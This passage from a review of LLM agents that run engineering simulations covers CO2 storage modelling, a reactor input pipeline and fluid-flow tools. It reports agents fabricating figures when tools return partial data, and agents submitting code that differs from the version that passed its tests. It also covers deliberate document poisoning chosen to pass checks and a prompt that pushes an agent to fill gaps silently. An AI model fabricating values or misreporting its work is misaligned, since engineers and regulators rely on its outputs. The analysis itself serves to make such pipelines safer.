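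Instructions are less effective when a tool returns something that looks complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made file reads, database queries and other tool calls fail in 2,100 runs with four language models. Agents made up an answer in 15.3% of runs when the tool denied access and in 38.3% when it returned only part of the data. In one case an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Telling the agents in the prompt never to invent values reduced made-up answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not reduce them with partial data, because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing.

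In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found the same contrast with six models. The models treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably coincidence.

The way a program fails therefore matters in simulation work. OrchestraBench's tool errors were visible to the agent, but a simulator that stops early and leaves a readable results file is more like the half-empty sales table.

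### From a wrong figure to an approved report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors through a chain that is closer to report writing. Four agents prepared financial analyses. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text, and the fourth reviewed it for internal consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer had no access to the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the first agent's output, shifting most of them by 15 to 40%. (Wilke's agents misread the bracket's arm length and thickness by 17%.)

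They describe four states that an error passes through:

1. **Raw fact:** the report gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion.
2. **Derived:** the analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% from the wrong figure.
3. **Narrative:** the writer explains the rise by "significant cost headwinds".
4. **Invisible:** the reviewer approves the explanation as sound.

Each change makes the original error harder to find. GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the filings, detected 72.0% of the altered numbers after the first agent and 50.9% after the fourth.

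Singh and Pawar turn this into a Markov model, in which an error's chance of moving to the next state depends only on its present state. After each of the first three agents, they placed a check, written as deterministic code, that compared the numbers with reference values and passed corrections to the next agent. The model's probability that an error moves on is the share of errors the check missed, which was 24.6% at the first check, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third.

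If 1,000 errors enter this chain, the model predicts that 246 get past the first check, 119 get past the second and 106 (10.6%) get past the third. Removing the first check raises the number that survive to 431, while removing only the third raises it to 119. Singh and Pawar conclude that the first check should come right after the step that extracts the figures, and that the third is hardly worth including.

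In the actual experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16.2% of the errors were still in the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and format changes, which can hide a wrong number from the check. The larger problem is that the probability model multiplies the probabilities as if the checks were independent, as the simplest calculation for a chain of steps does. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. The later checks caught about five of the roughly 85 errors that the first one missed, where the probability model would predict 48. All three use the same method, so they tend to miss the same errors.

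The model also overstates how quickly errors become undetectable. Its probabilities are shares of all 346 planted errors, including those that had already disappeared from the text. By the third check, only about a quarter remained. If that check flagged only errors that were present, it caught more than 40% of them, compared with the 10.7% the model uses.

With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived, and with a single check at the end, 58.4% did. The final check could only report errors, not correct them or send the work back, so it had almost no way of lowering the number. Singh and Pawar take the small difference as evidence that timing matters more than method, but a late check that returns the work to an earlier stage could do much better.

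The advice to check numbers right after extraction also makes sense for simulators, perhaps even more than for financial reports. Anyone with a ruler can check whether an arm is 125 mm long. A peak stress of 480 MPa depends on the length, thickness, load and supports together, so an engineer can't tell from the stress alone which of them is wrong. Simulation pipelines have the advantage that the input deck remains on disk, where a reviewer late in the pipeline can open it, whereas the reviewer in this experiment had only prose. However, the experiment's checks had the correct figures to compare with, which an engineer has only after measuring the part.

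Corrections can also get lost. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent did not adopt the right one. This leaves a gap in a financial report. In a simulator's input deck, the missing value might stop the run, or the simulator might use a default without warning.

### Errors in the documentation

The agents in these experiments had correct instructions for their tools. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what happens when the documentation is wrong. The researchers collected 600 correct sequences of tool calls from each of four language models, then changed the input in 15 ways and compared the new calls with the old ones. Six of the changes damaged the tools' documentation, four changed the user's request and five changed what the tools returned.

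The most worrying outcome is task deviation, Xiong and colleagues' term for when the agent fills in values that do not match the request, such as the wrong region or date. The call can appear to succeed, so the error can go unnoticed. The table shows how often this happened, in percent, for five of the changes.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
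| Field names in the tool's output put into another naming style | 19.0 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Descriptions of required parameters removed | 19.0 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Descriptions taken from an unrelated tool | 27.8 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 11.7 |
| Wrong data types in the documentation | 46.0 | 49.0 | 37.8 | 14.2 |
| First piece of information missing from the user's request | 58.2 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 41.7 |

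The first row is a useful baseline because a different naming style should hardly matter, so the 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo probably reflects mostly the model's variation from run to run. Compared with that, removing a description did little harm to this model's choice of values, while a wrong data type (for example, text instead of a number) did a lot. In the documentation, wrong information was worse than missing information. In the user's request, missing information was worst of all, because the models made up values to fill the gap. An agent that receives a drawing with no material specified might similarly make one up.

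All four models are old, and current ones may cope better. The choice of changes is a more lasting limitation. A description from an unrelated tool is easy to notice, and the altered tool outputs had different labels or broken formatting but no wrong measurements. For a simulator, the danger is a page that looks right but gives the wrong unit, sign convention or default value, and none of the 15 changes tests this.

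In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent a commercial data service the same query with a company-size filter written in two ways. The service returned 28,417 results with "51,200". With "51-200" it returned 160,884, the same number as with no filter, and gave no error message. A simulator that skips a setting it does not recognise would fail in the same way.

Defaults can also change the simulated physics even when the manual has no mistakes. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026), an agent rebuilt a model using a component that treats the fluid as compressible by default. The agent logged its assumptions but omitted this one because it had never considered compressibility as a choice.

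### If the corruption is deliberate

The errors discussed so far were accidents or imitations of accidents. Singh and Pawar stress that a wrong figure can become an approved conclusion even without malicious agents. But an agent that retrieves documents also depends on everyone who can edit them, and a deliberate change differs from an accident in ways that affect the checks.

Deliberate errors differ from random ones mainly because someone who knows the checks can choose a value that passes them. In Singh and Pawar's tests, the best model detected 98% of the altered percentages, which were often implausible, but only 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which could easily have been real. Detection rates for random errors therefore probably overstate how many deliberate errors would be detected.

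Agreement between sources, such as two manuals that give the same value, is weaker evidence if the same person could have changed both. Running the agent again does not help check the value either, since it will probably retrieve the same page.

*AgentCheck* (2026) planted twelve kinds of fault in the responses of agents' tools. On average, the five agent setups it tested handled 92% of the security cases correctly but only 48% of the cases with poor data quality. An agent that does well in security tests may therefore still mishandle a deliberate change that looks like ordinary bad data.

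Checks that do not use the document work equally well however the error got into it. For example, a hand calculation with material values from a separate, trusted source will expose a false stiffness in a manual. Restricting who can edit the document collection also helps, as does keeping a provenance record that shows which results used a page later found to be false.

### Tracing a failure back and redoing what depended on it

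Containing an error takes more than finding it, because other results may already depend on it. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, attributes each error in a chain of three agents to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. Structured, recorded handoffs between the agents raised accuracy in 17 of 24 combinations of models and test sets. Attributing errors this way requires the correct answer, which is available for the study's multiple-choice questions but not for a new simulation.

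*EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies tracing to a real simulator. Its agent prepares, runs and evaluates OpenFOAM flow simulations in four stages: planning, writing the input deck, running the solver and extracting the results. It can consult written guidance and reference material but does not analyse images. In the plan, it labels each decision as explicitly requested, derived from the request, a permitted default or unresolved. If an unresolved assumption affects the physics, the agent stops until someone clarifies it, which is the right response when a drawing does not name the material.

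Each automatic check can end in "pass", "fail" or "unknown". Missing evidence counts as unknown and, like a failure, triggers a diagnosis of the earliest stage that could be responsible. If a requested quantity is missing but the flow data exists, only the extraction needs to be rerun. If a boundary condition is wrong, the agent returns to the input deck. It then marks everything that depended on the faulty stage as invalid and regenerates it. The old files remain readable but no longer count as evidence.

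This last rule prevents a repaired simulation from passing because of results obtained before the repair. Hamdi and colleagues found a related problem in their study of code for stress and vibration analysis, where agents sometimes submitted code that differed from the version that had passed the tests. Of 15 such cases, 14 came from a setup that checked only whether the latest run had ended without an error code.

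Yin and colleagues compared EasyFoam with three other OpenFOAM agents, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They counted a task as accepted if the simulation ran to completion, passed numerical checks and gave the required physical results.

| System | Standard tasks (126): completed | Standard tasks: accepted | Harder tasks (100): completed | Harder tasks: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
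| Foam-Agent | 75 | 5 | 27 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 21 | 13 | 0 |
| EasyFoam | 123 | 52 | 72 | 6 |

EasyFoam clearly did best, but tracing failures to the faulty stage explains only a small part of its lead. On a subset of 63 standard tasks, the full system had 35 accepted results. It had 32 when it repeated the whole case after a failure instead of returning to the faulty stage, and 31 when it made no repairs. Removing the written guidance as well lowered the number to 23. The three-task difference between tracing and repeating the whole case could be chance, so the evidence for the guidance is stronger than the evidence for the tracing.

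Individual runs show more clearly what tracing can do. In one task, a stopping rule left over from a tutorial in the input deck made the solver stop after 145 of the 500 requested iterations and report that it had converged. The version without repairs identified the rule but left it in place. The full system removed it, ran the solver again and passed every check. In another task, the simulation had finished properly, but a checking program did not recognise the log line that gave the final time because the line began with a space. The version that repeated whole cases ran the entire simulation again and got the same error, as in OrchestraBench, where retrying without removing the cause also reproduced the failure. The full system removed the space from the output.

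An error can be traced only after a check detects a problem. Among EasyFoam's harder tasks, 56 simulations passed the numerical checks but failed the physical ones. In 51 of these, the agent had extracted the requested quantities, but at least one, such as a bubble's shape or a flow rate, differed from the reference simulation. The agent could not see the reference values while it worked, so it had no sign that it needed to revisit earlier steps.

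## AutoSAM: reactor documents turned into simulator input through a file people can review

Singh and Pawar's experiment suggests checking extracted values before any later step uses them. *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that allows such a check. It reads reactor documents and writes the values it finds into a file that an engineer can correct before the agent writes the simulator's input.

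The simulator is the System Analysis Module (SAM), developed by Argonne National Laboratory in the US for advanced reactors, which use coolants such as liquid sodium or molten salt instead of ordinary water. SAM treats a plant as a network of pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and core channels, and calculates flow, pressure and temperature along each of them. Hu, Zou and colleagues describe it in *SAM* as a fast tool of modest fidelity for whole plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it in licensing and, according to R&D World's *SAM Reactor System Analysis Code*, chose it as its main system tool for design-basis accidents (those a plant must be designed to withstand) in advanced reactors. An error in SAM's input can make a safety margin look larger than it is.

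AutoSAM combines retrieval with image analysis, but users ran the simulator, SAM, themselves. Abulawi and colleagues, of Texas A&M University and Argonne, do not name the language model behind the agent. Their evidence comes from four demonstrations rather than a controlled test.

### From documents to an input deck

SAM is closed-source, so language models have seen little of its input format in training. To make up for this, the agent always has a set of instructions on how an input deck is structured, with a few examples, and it can search SAM's user guide and theory manual. The user's own documents go through seven steps:

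1. Nougat, a model from Meta that converts images of scientific pages into text, extracts the paragraphs, tables and equations from each PDF. It skips the figures.
2. A vision-language model looks at an image of every page and describes each figure in words. It does the same for drawings that the user supplies as separate files.
3. An embedding model turns the text and the descriptions into vectors, which the system stores with the file name and page number.
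4. The agent searches these vectors for the values it needs, such as a pipe's length, and gets back the closest passages with their page references.
5. The agent writes the values and their sources into an intermediate file in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. An engineer can edit this file.
6. The agent combines the YAML file with any spreadsheets from the user and writes the SAM input deck.
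7. A validation tool checks the deck. Deterministic code looks for missing sections and can also check units, connections and boundary conditions. The tool then gives the agent instructions for a further check of its own.

### What a description leaves out

After the second step, the agent works only from a figure's description. Later searches cannot find a dimension that the description omits, and they return an invented dimension like any other fact.

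In *RADIANT-LLM*, the same group (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a related system that answers questions about nuclear documents. They had several models describe three textbook pages with figures, and asked 15 questions. Visual recall, the share of the necessary facts from the figures that appeared in the answers, was 99% for GPT-5.2, about 50% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, and 18% for GPT-4o.

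One figure showed a gate with labelled dimensions of 10 and 6 feet. GPT-4o reported that the figure contained no geometric information. GPT-4.1 mistook the numbers on the plot's axes for lengths and gave a width of 4, and GPT-5.1 invented vertical dimensions of 2 and 4 feet.

Ndum and colleagues then let GPT-4o answer the same questions from GPT-5.2's descriptions. GPT-4o's visual recall rose from 18% to 74%, and the share of unsupported claims in its answers fell from 48% to 10%, so its own descriptions had mostly been what limited it. A strong model given a poor description would presumably do badly, because it could not look at the figure again. The test is small, and the published scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are identical to four decimal places on two of the three pages, which looks like a copying error. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o does not depend on those scores.

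One alternative is to search the images directly instead of searching text descriptions of them. In *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), this improved a standard measure of search quality by 32%, though on only 40 questions about financial documents. Another is to check the description early, as *Sketch2Simulation* (2026) does with a second agent when turning process sketches into simulation models. AutoSAM already stores page numbers, so its agent could also return to the page with a specific question, much as BlueprintAgent re-examines a drawing when a rule fails.

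Connections between parts are especially easy to lose. *FlowExtract* (2026) points out that converting a diagram's layout into unordered text discards the positions that show what connects to what. It cites a test on 13,858 flowcharts in which every model scored below 0.30 out of 1 on connections, although those models were from the generation of GPT-4V and Claude 3. In *Enginuity* (2026), newer models located 61 to 87% of the components in figures from military service manuals but described them much less well. (The scoring counted matching words, which made the descriptions look worse than they were.)

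Much of this difficulty was absent from AutoSAM's hardest drawing, which showed a reactor loop as straight segments with coordinates printed at the corners and end points. The agent could calculate each length by subtraction, and a description that includes the coordinates loses very little. Ordinary piping diagrams are usually not to scale and lack these coordinates, so this result may not carry over to them.

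### Four test cases

Abulawi and colleagues tried the agent on four models of increasing complexity. All four decks ran, and the results followed the expected trends.

| Model | Sources | Trends in the results |
|---|---|---|
| One-metre vertical sodium pipe without heating | Spreadsheet | Constant temperature, falling pressure |
| Fuel channel whose chain reaction weakens as the fuel heats up | Spreadsheet | Fuel warms with the coolant, reactivity falls, both level off |
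| Core of the Advanced Burner Test Reactor, a sodium-cooled design, as five parallel channels | Drawing and PDF | Uneven flow between channels, falling pressure, rising temperature |
| Main loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment | Drawing, PDF and extra data from the user | Salt heats up in the core and cools in the heat exchanger |

(Reactivity measures whether a chain reaction is growing or dying away.)

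These trends are a weak test. The pipe, for example, has no heat source, so the sodium leaves at the same temperature it entered, whatever the pipe's diameter or the sodium's speed and density. Most of the values in the spreadsheet could have been wrong without changing that result.

In the second case, the temperature of the incoming coolant rises by 100 kelvin in ten seconds. Any negative feedback coefficient then makes the reactivity fall, even one that is ten times too strong, so checking the size of the fall would have been a better test than checking only that it happens. The fuel produces no heat in this model, so it should end up 100 kelvin hotter, and with a constant coefficient the change in reactivity should be 100 times that coefficient.

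In the sodium-cooled core, an error could pass every trend check and still affect safety. The user fixes the speed of the incoming sodium (3.25 metres per second) and the total heat (250 megawatts). The temperature rise is the heat divided by the product of the mass flow and the sodium's specific heat. If the agent read the inlet pipe's diameter as 10% too large, the pipe's area and the mass flow would be 21% too high. The temperature rise would then be 17% too low, so a true rise of 150 kelvin would appear as 124. The simulated reactor would run cooler than the real one, but pressure would still fall along the core, temperature would still rise, and the flow would still divide unevenly.

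The last case allowed a stronger test because the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment was a real reactor that ran in the 1960s. Comparing the simulation with temperatures measured there would have been a form of validation. Abulawi and colleagues compared the simulation only with the expected pattern, and they leave comparison with human-written input decks to future work.

The AutoSAM paper reports one error that was caught after a user was concerned about the high pressure in the sodium-cooled core. The agent traced it to a wrong form loss coefficient, K, which sets how much pressure the flow loses at an inlet, a bend or a junction. The loss is Kρv²/2, where ρ is the density and v the speed. The agent suggested a correction and updated the input deck.

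Abulawi and colleagues do not give the wrong value, but the formula shows which errors a user is likely to notice. Sodium at this temperature has a density of about 870 kilograms per cubic metre, so ρv²/2 is about 4,600 pascals at the inlet speed. Entering K as 50 instead of 0.5 would add 0.23 megapascals, more than twice the outlet pressure, while entering it as 1 would add only 0.002 megapascals.

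Smaller errors still matter when channels run in parallel, because more coolant flows through channels with less resistance. With five otherwise identical channels, setting one channel's total resistance 20% too low in the deck would give it about 9% too much flow, and the simulator would underpredict its coolant's temperature rise by about 8%. The overall pressure would barely change, so a user watching the pressure would have no reason to ask about the resistance.

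### Complete extraction and correct extraction

Abulawi and colleagues also measured how much of the available information reached the models. The agent used all 30 spreadsheet values in the first case and all 49 in the second. In the other two cases combined, it found 45 of 51 expected items in the PDF text (88%) and recovered all 37 attributes it needed from the drawings. They report these results as percentages in the abstract, but caution in the main text that the results describe coverage and are not a formal assessment of quality.

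The completeness measure does not show whether values are correct. Wilke's agents supplied all ten dimensions of the shelf bracket, which would count as 100% completeness, but half of the measured values were outside the agents' ±15% bands. A spreadsheet value can also count as used when the agent has used it incorrectly, for example by entering an inlet temperature of 355 °C as 355 where the deck needs 628 kelvin.

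The 37 attributes from the drawings included positions and lengths that the agent had inferred. Counting these as recovered makes sense for measuring coverage, but inferred values seem the most likely to be wrong, and the paper does not report how many of the 37 were correct. Even a very accurate agent would leave errors for a reviewer to find. The two document-based models needed an average of 44 extracted items each. If each item were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, more than a third of models that size would still contain at least one error.

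Abulawi and colleagues note that the models ran without the six items missing from the PDF text. Either the models did not need these values, or the values came from somewhere else, such as the user's extra data, an assumption by the agent or a default in SAM. These cases are very different for a reviewer, who cannot tell from a successful run which one occurred.

### The intermediate file as a review point

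The YAML file is AutoSAM's main safeguard. It holds the extracted parameters with references to their sources, and the engineer can change it before the agent writes the deck. The following entries are illustrative and do not come from AutoSAM:

```yaml
# Illustrative example with invented values
inlet_pipe:
  diameter:
    value: 0.75
    unit: m
    source: design_report.pdf, page 12, figure 3
    assumed: false
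  form_loss_coefficient:
    value: 0.5
    unit: none
    source: none
    assumed: true
    reason: typical value for a sharp-edged inlet
```

A reviewer can check the diameter against the figure on page 12. The coefficient has no source page, so the reviewer has to decide whether this inlet really is sharp-edged. The flag lets the reviewer start with the assumed values, which makes it more useful than the uniform ±15% on the bracket's dimensions.

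However, "assumed: false" only means that the agent classified the value as sourced. The diameter could still come from a faulty description of figure 3, and the reviewer will notice the error only by looking at the figure itself. Recording whether each value came from text, a figure or a calculation would help, because reviewers should probably check values from figures first.

The page reference can be wrong too. When Ndum and colleagues tested their system on 250 documents, people who inspected the citations judged that 86% of them, on average, supported something in the answer. A reference to the wrong page is easy to discover because the value will not be there. Results can also vary between runs. With 100 documents, visual recall was 8% in one run and 100% in another with identical settings. Abulawi and colleagues do not report repeated runs for AutoSAM.

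Gaps are harder to review than values because readers tend to check what is on the page. The agent also cannot flag a choice it did not identify, such as the compressible fluid in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*. A fixed list of required fields would help, because deterministic code could then print every empty field, including any the agent missed.

Generating the file makes human review possible. Abulawi and colleagues write that it enforces review, but they do not describe a mechanism that stops the agent until someone approves the file, and an engineer in a hurry could go straight to the deck. The file is a sensible design, but AutoSAM does not report which errors reviewers found in the four cases or measure how many errors people catch with it.

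### What enters after the review

Some of the deck's contents never pass through the YAML file. The agent uses spreadsheet data only when it writes the deck, so a reviewer who approves the file has not checked whether the agent will put those values in the right places. For the molten-salt loop, the user's extra data included component dimensions and pump specifications, which matter as much as anything from the PDF.

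The larger problem is the prompt for writing the deck, which instructs the agent to "infer and synthesize all missing blocks", along with missing functions, boundary conditions and solver parameters, by following good engineering practice. The resulting deck is supposed to run without human intervention. Elsewhere, Abulawi and colleagues stress that the agent identifies gaps and labels the values it substitutes as assumptions.

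The two instructions are compatible if the agent labels everything it fills in. But the agent can fill gaps after the engineer has approved the YAML file, so the labels may appear only as comments in a long input deck. The labelling also depends on the language model reporting each gap it fills. The instruction to produce a deck that runs encourages the agent to fill gaps, but the deck will run whether or not the agent labels them.

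Banning the agent from filling any gaps would be too strict, because reactor documents rarely specify a solver's time step or convergence limit and someone has to choose them. Boundary conditions are different because they change which physical problem SAM solves. A reasonable rule, similar to EasyFoam's, would let the agent propose numerical settings and label them as proposals, but require the user to supply any missing geometry, materials or boundary conditions.

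RADIANT-LLM, the group's other system, is stricter and refuses to answer if a question requires a figure and the search returns no figure description. That rule is easy to enforce in code, but it applies only when the search finds nothing. A search that returns the closest few descriptions will usually return something, even if none of it contains the answer.

The simplest improvement to AutoSAM may be a second comparison, between the approved YAML file and the deck. Both are structured text, so a program could list every value in the deck that is neither in the approved file nor the result of a known unit conversion. The engineer would then see the late additions before running SAM. *Reliability by Architecture* divides the work in the same way, leaving interpretation to the language model and giving construction, calculation and checking to deterministic code. Code can also write the log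 of assumptions.

### Running and repairing simulations automatically

In the four test cases, users ran SAM by hand, passed its error messages back to the agent and analysed the output. Abulawi and colleagues do not report how many rounds each deck needed, so it is unclear how much help the agent needed to produce a working deck. The manual work also gave users a reason to look at the results, which is probably how one of them noticed the high pressure.

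According to Texas A&M Engineering's *Using text generating AI to power nuclear research* (2025), the group's earlier agent AutoFLUKA already automatically edited input files, ran the radiation simulator FLUKA and plotted the results. The AutoSAM paper mentions subsequent work on running SAM and analysing its output automatically, and a tool that uses an error database to resolve errors. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) reports that when a simulation stops, the group's agents diagnose the error, try to fix it and record it for later use. Yang Liu, who leads the group, says there that a person should always be involved, but that "you just need to verify".

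An agent makes this kind of repair only when SAM visibly fails, so a wrong diameter that still lets SAM run would add nothing to the database. Repairs can also change the deck after the review. If SAM stops because the pressure is unrealistic, an agent might get it running again by changing a boundary condition that an engineer has already approved. Writing each repair back into the YAML file, with a new flag and a new approval, would keep the file and the deck consistent. Someone should also review the stored fix, because the agent may apply it to the next reactor.

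The group's next project, SHIELD, is meant to cover the whole process. According to the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science's *Data science lab receives Genesis Mission grant award from Department of Energy* (2026), SHIELD will retrieve references, prepare and run simulations, diagnose errors and assemble reports. The first tests will be safety analyses of sodium-cooled reactors at Oklo and analyses of heat and stress at Westinghouse. The team expects to cut the time for safety analysis and licensing work by roughly 30% but has announced no target for the error rate.

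SHIELD will log every action, and engineers will approve "every consequential step". Liu (2026), in *SMART Lab Selected for Three Major DOE Research Projects*, similarly promises expert approval "at critical stages". Neither announcement defines "consequential" or "critical". In AutoSAM's pipeline, filling in missing boundary conditions would have to count as consequential, even though it looks like routine formatting.

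## Carbon-dioxide storage simulations: why retrieving the documentation was not enough

Companies can store carbon dioxide (CO₂) by injecting it into porous rock deep underground, beneath a layer of dense caprock that stops it from rising. Regulatory assessments draw on simulations of where the CO₂ will go and how much the pressure will rise. GEOS, an open-source simulator, can model both fluid flow and rock deformation. Its input files, called decks, are written in XML, a text format made of nested, labelled elements. The format has roughly 275 types of element and nearly 3,000 attributes, and it changes between releases, so a language model that writes a deck from memory will often get the structure wrong. The obvious remedy is to give the model the current documentation.

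In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) of Stanford University measured how much retrieving the documentation helps. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write GEOS input decks from plain-language requests. Their system combines retrieval with a simulator but does not analyse images. The main evidence is a controlled comparison of 80 attempts.

### What the model writes and what the code writes

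The language model extracts values from the request, such as the dimensions of the site and the length of the simulation. It chooses how to build the mesh, writes the parts of the deck that the researchers have no ready-made code for, and proposes repairs when a run fails. Deterministic code retrieves example decks, corrects and completes what the model wrote, runs GEOS and checks the results.

The comparison covers three aids. "Grounding" gives the model text to read, including documentation of the current format, retrieved example decks, and fixed instructions that the researchers wrote during development. The model can still misapply any of it. "Normalization" is code that edits the finished deck by adding missing declarations, repairing references between its parts, converting units and matching rock layers to regions of the mesh. "Synthesis" is code that calculates values from other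 values and writes those parts of the deck itself.

The initial pressure shows why synthesis might be necessary. Pressure underground comes roughly from the weight of the brine above, so it depends on the brine's density. At a depth of 2 km, it is 19.7 MPa if the density is 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and 21.7 MPa if it is 1,100. (These numbers are illustrative, not from the paper.) A well that operates at a fixed pressure injects CO₂ only if that pressure is higher than the pressure in the rock. If the model uses the density of fresh water and sets the well to 21 MPa, both choices look sensible, but the well cannot inject anything if the rock contains the denser brine. The synthesis code calculates the rock's pressure using the density from the fluid model that GEOS will use, then sets the well's pressure relative to it.

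### Eighty attempts at two problems

In the first problem, a plume of CO₂ gas is already in the rock and drifts upward for a year. In the second, the rock is full of brine, and one well injects CO₂ while another extracts fluid. With repair switched off, Taverniers and colleagues ran each problem ten times with each of four setups. They accepted an attempt only if the simulation ran to completion, passed the physics checks and matched the request.

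| Setup | Decks with valid structure | Accepted, plume | Accepted, two wells | Accepted in total (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 5 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 (0–16.1%) |
| With grounding | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 (0–16.1%) |
| With grounding and normalization | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 (0–16.1%) |
| With grounding, normalization and synthesis | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 (83.9–100%) |

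The documentation and examples corrected the structure of every deck, but none of the simulations was acceptable. In the third setup, all ten plume decks had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well decks broke the requested relation between well pressure and rock pressure, and the tenth exceeded a pressure limit before the run. A manual can explain where these values go in the deck, but it can't provide the right ones because they depend on the site's depth and fluid.

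The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference. But they apply only to further attempts at these two problems, and we can't infer from 20 successes how the system would do on a third.

The experiment's design also partly explains the jump from 0 to 20. The researchers wrote both the code that calculates the initial state and the checks that require it. With repair off, the model received no feedback that its pressures had failed. The comparison also didn't include an agent that writes and runs its own short program to calculate the pressure, which might have passed without synthesis. The result is good evidence for calculating such values instead of letting a model write them down directly, but weaker evidence that experts must write the code in advance.

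Normalization helps only in combination with synthesis, which the table does not show because the aids were added one at a time. In the table, adding normalization left the number of accepted simulations at zero. In a separate test, Taverniers and colleagues took 20 decks that the model had written with grounding and put each through synthesis with and without normalization. Normalization raised the number of accepted simulations from 9 to 20. All 11 failures without it stopped before the first time step. Most of the failing decks lacked a regional pressure calculation that the synthesis code needed to set the wells, and one defined the same material component twice. Adding the aids one at a time also meant that no setup had synthesis without grounding, so the table cannot show whether the documentation is still necessary once code does the rest.

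### A balanced account of the wrong injection

Taverniers and colleagues check both the physics and the fidelity to the request, before and after the run.

| Check | What it examines | Example of an error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The deck | An element that GEOS does not recognise |
| Physical limits on the input | The deck | Rock with a negative density |
| Input fidelity | The deck and the request | The wrong injection rate |
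| Physics of the result | The results | More CO₂ in the rock than the wells injected |
| Output fidelity | The results and the request | Stored CO₂ that keeps rising after injection should have stopped |

The system withholds acceptance if a required check fails or gives a warning, or if the data for it is missing.

An error during development showed why physics checks are not enough. The request was to inject 2 kilograms of CO₂ per second for 1,460 days and then monitor the site without injection until day 3,650. The model's input files set the rate to 5 or 10 kilograms per second and did not stop injection on time. The mass-balance check still passed because the increase in stored CO₂ matched the amount injected in the simulation.

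The request amounts to about 252 million kilograms. If injection at the wrong rates continued to the last day, the simulated site received between 6 and 13 times that amount. This is a serious error because simulations like these help determine how much pressure a site can take. Checking conservation of mass cannot reveal the error, since mass is conserved at any injection rate.

*Agentic Scientific Simulation* relies on a similar guarantee. Its reservoir simulator completes a run only if errors in mass conservation are below set limits and the solver has converged, so the paper treats completion as a certificate of physical validity. A run at 10 kilograms per second could also meet those conditions. The paper acknowledges that completion doesn't show whether the simulation is the one the user meant.

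Taverniers and colleagues responded by having code write the injection schedule. Fidelity checks then compare the rate and period in the input deck with those requested, and the stored mass with the requested 252 million kilograms. Five complete runs passed, with a median time of 2.4 minutes. These runs repeat the problem that had exposed the error, so they show that the fix works for that problem.

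Fidelity checks written this way cover only the requirements someone thought to include. Song and colleagues' check for MOOSE decks is more systematic. It reconstructs all the equations it can recognise and reports the rest as unresolved. When they tested it on altered expert decks, it accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged, such as renamed variables or reordered blocks. Of 1,313 changes to the physics, it flagged 1,286 as violations and accepted none of the other 27. The method requires a simulator whose input lists the terms of the equations one by one, and it does not assess the mesh or the accuracy of the solution.

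Song and colleagues found that such a check is only as good as the specification it relies on. In the GEOS system, the language model extracts the requested values from the text, and Taverniers and colleagues do not report how often it extracts them incorrectly.

### Seven planted defects

Taverniers and colleagues tested what the checks on the results can catch alone. They switched off all pre-run checks and planted seven defects, one at a time, in a valid deck for a site with two fault zones.

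| Defect | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Negative stiffness of the rock | GEOS stopped |
| Impossible Poisson's ratio (sideways bulging under load) | GEOS stopped |
| Reference to a region that does not exist | GEOS stopped |
| Rock grains softer than the rock as a whole | GEOS stopped |
| Pores taking up 180% of the rock's volume | Run completed, physics check failed |
| Caprock as permeable as the storage rock | Run completed, all physics checks passed |
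| Negative density of the rock | Run completed, all physics checks passed |

The check on the results missed the negative rock density because it tests the fluid's density instead. In normal operation, an earlier check would reject the input deck before the run.

The caprock error is more worrying. A storage site fails if its caprock lets CO₂ through, yet the simulation's output matched that of the correct deck, presumably because the simulated period was too short for the difference to show. The permeability is also a normal value for rock, so a check on physical limits would not flag it. Only a comparison of each layer with the request can expose the error. One of the system's general fidelity checks does compare permeabilities, but it passes if any value in the deck is within a factor of 12 of the requested one, so it can catch a unit-conversion mistake but not a correct value in the wrong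 layer.

In another test, the researchers fed wrong numbers directly to the physics checks, which detected all 15 errors without a false alarm. But in the test with seven defects, two never produced a wrong value in any quantity that the checks examined, so the checks could not detect them.

Numerical settings can also produce a wrong result that passes the physics checks. Taverniers and colleagues made the initial time step of a valid simulation 1,000 times longer and disabled a safeguard in the solver. The run completed and passed every physics check, although its results differed from the original by up to 8.6%. Only a comparison with the original run revealed the discrepancy, and a user with a new problem has no such run. General mathematical checks, such as repeating the simulation with a smaller time step, can be done without a reference run.

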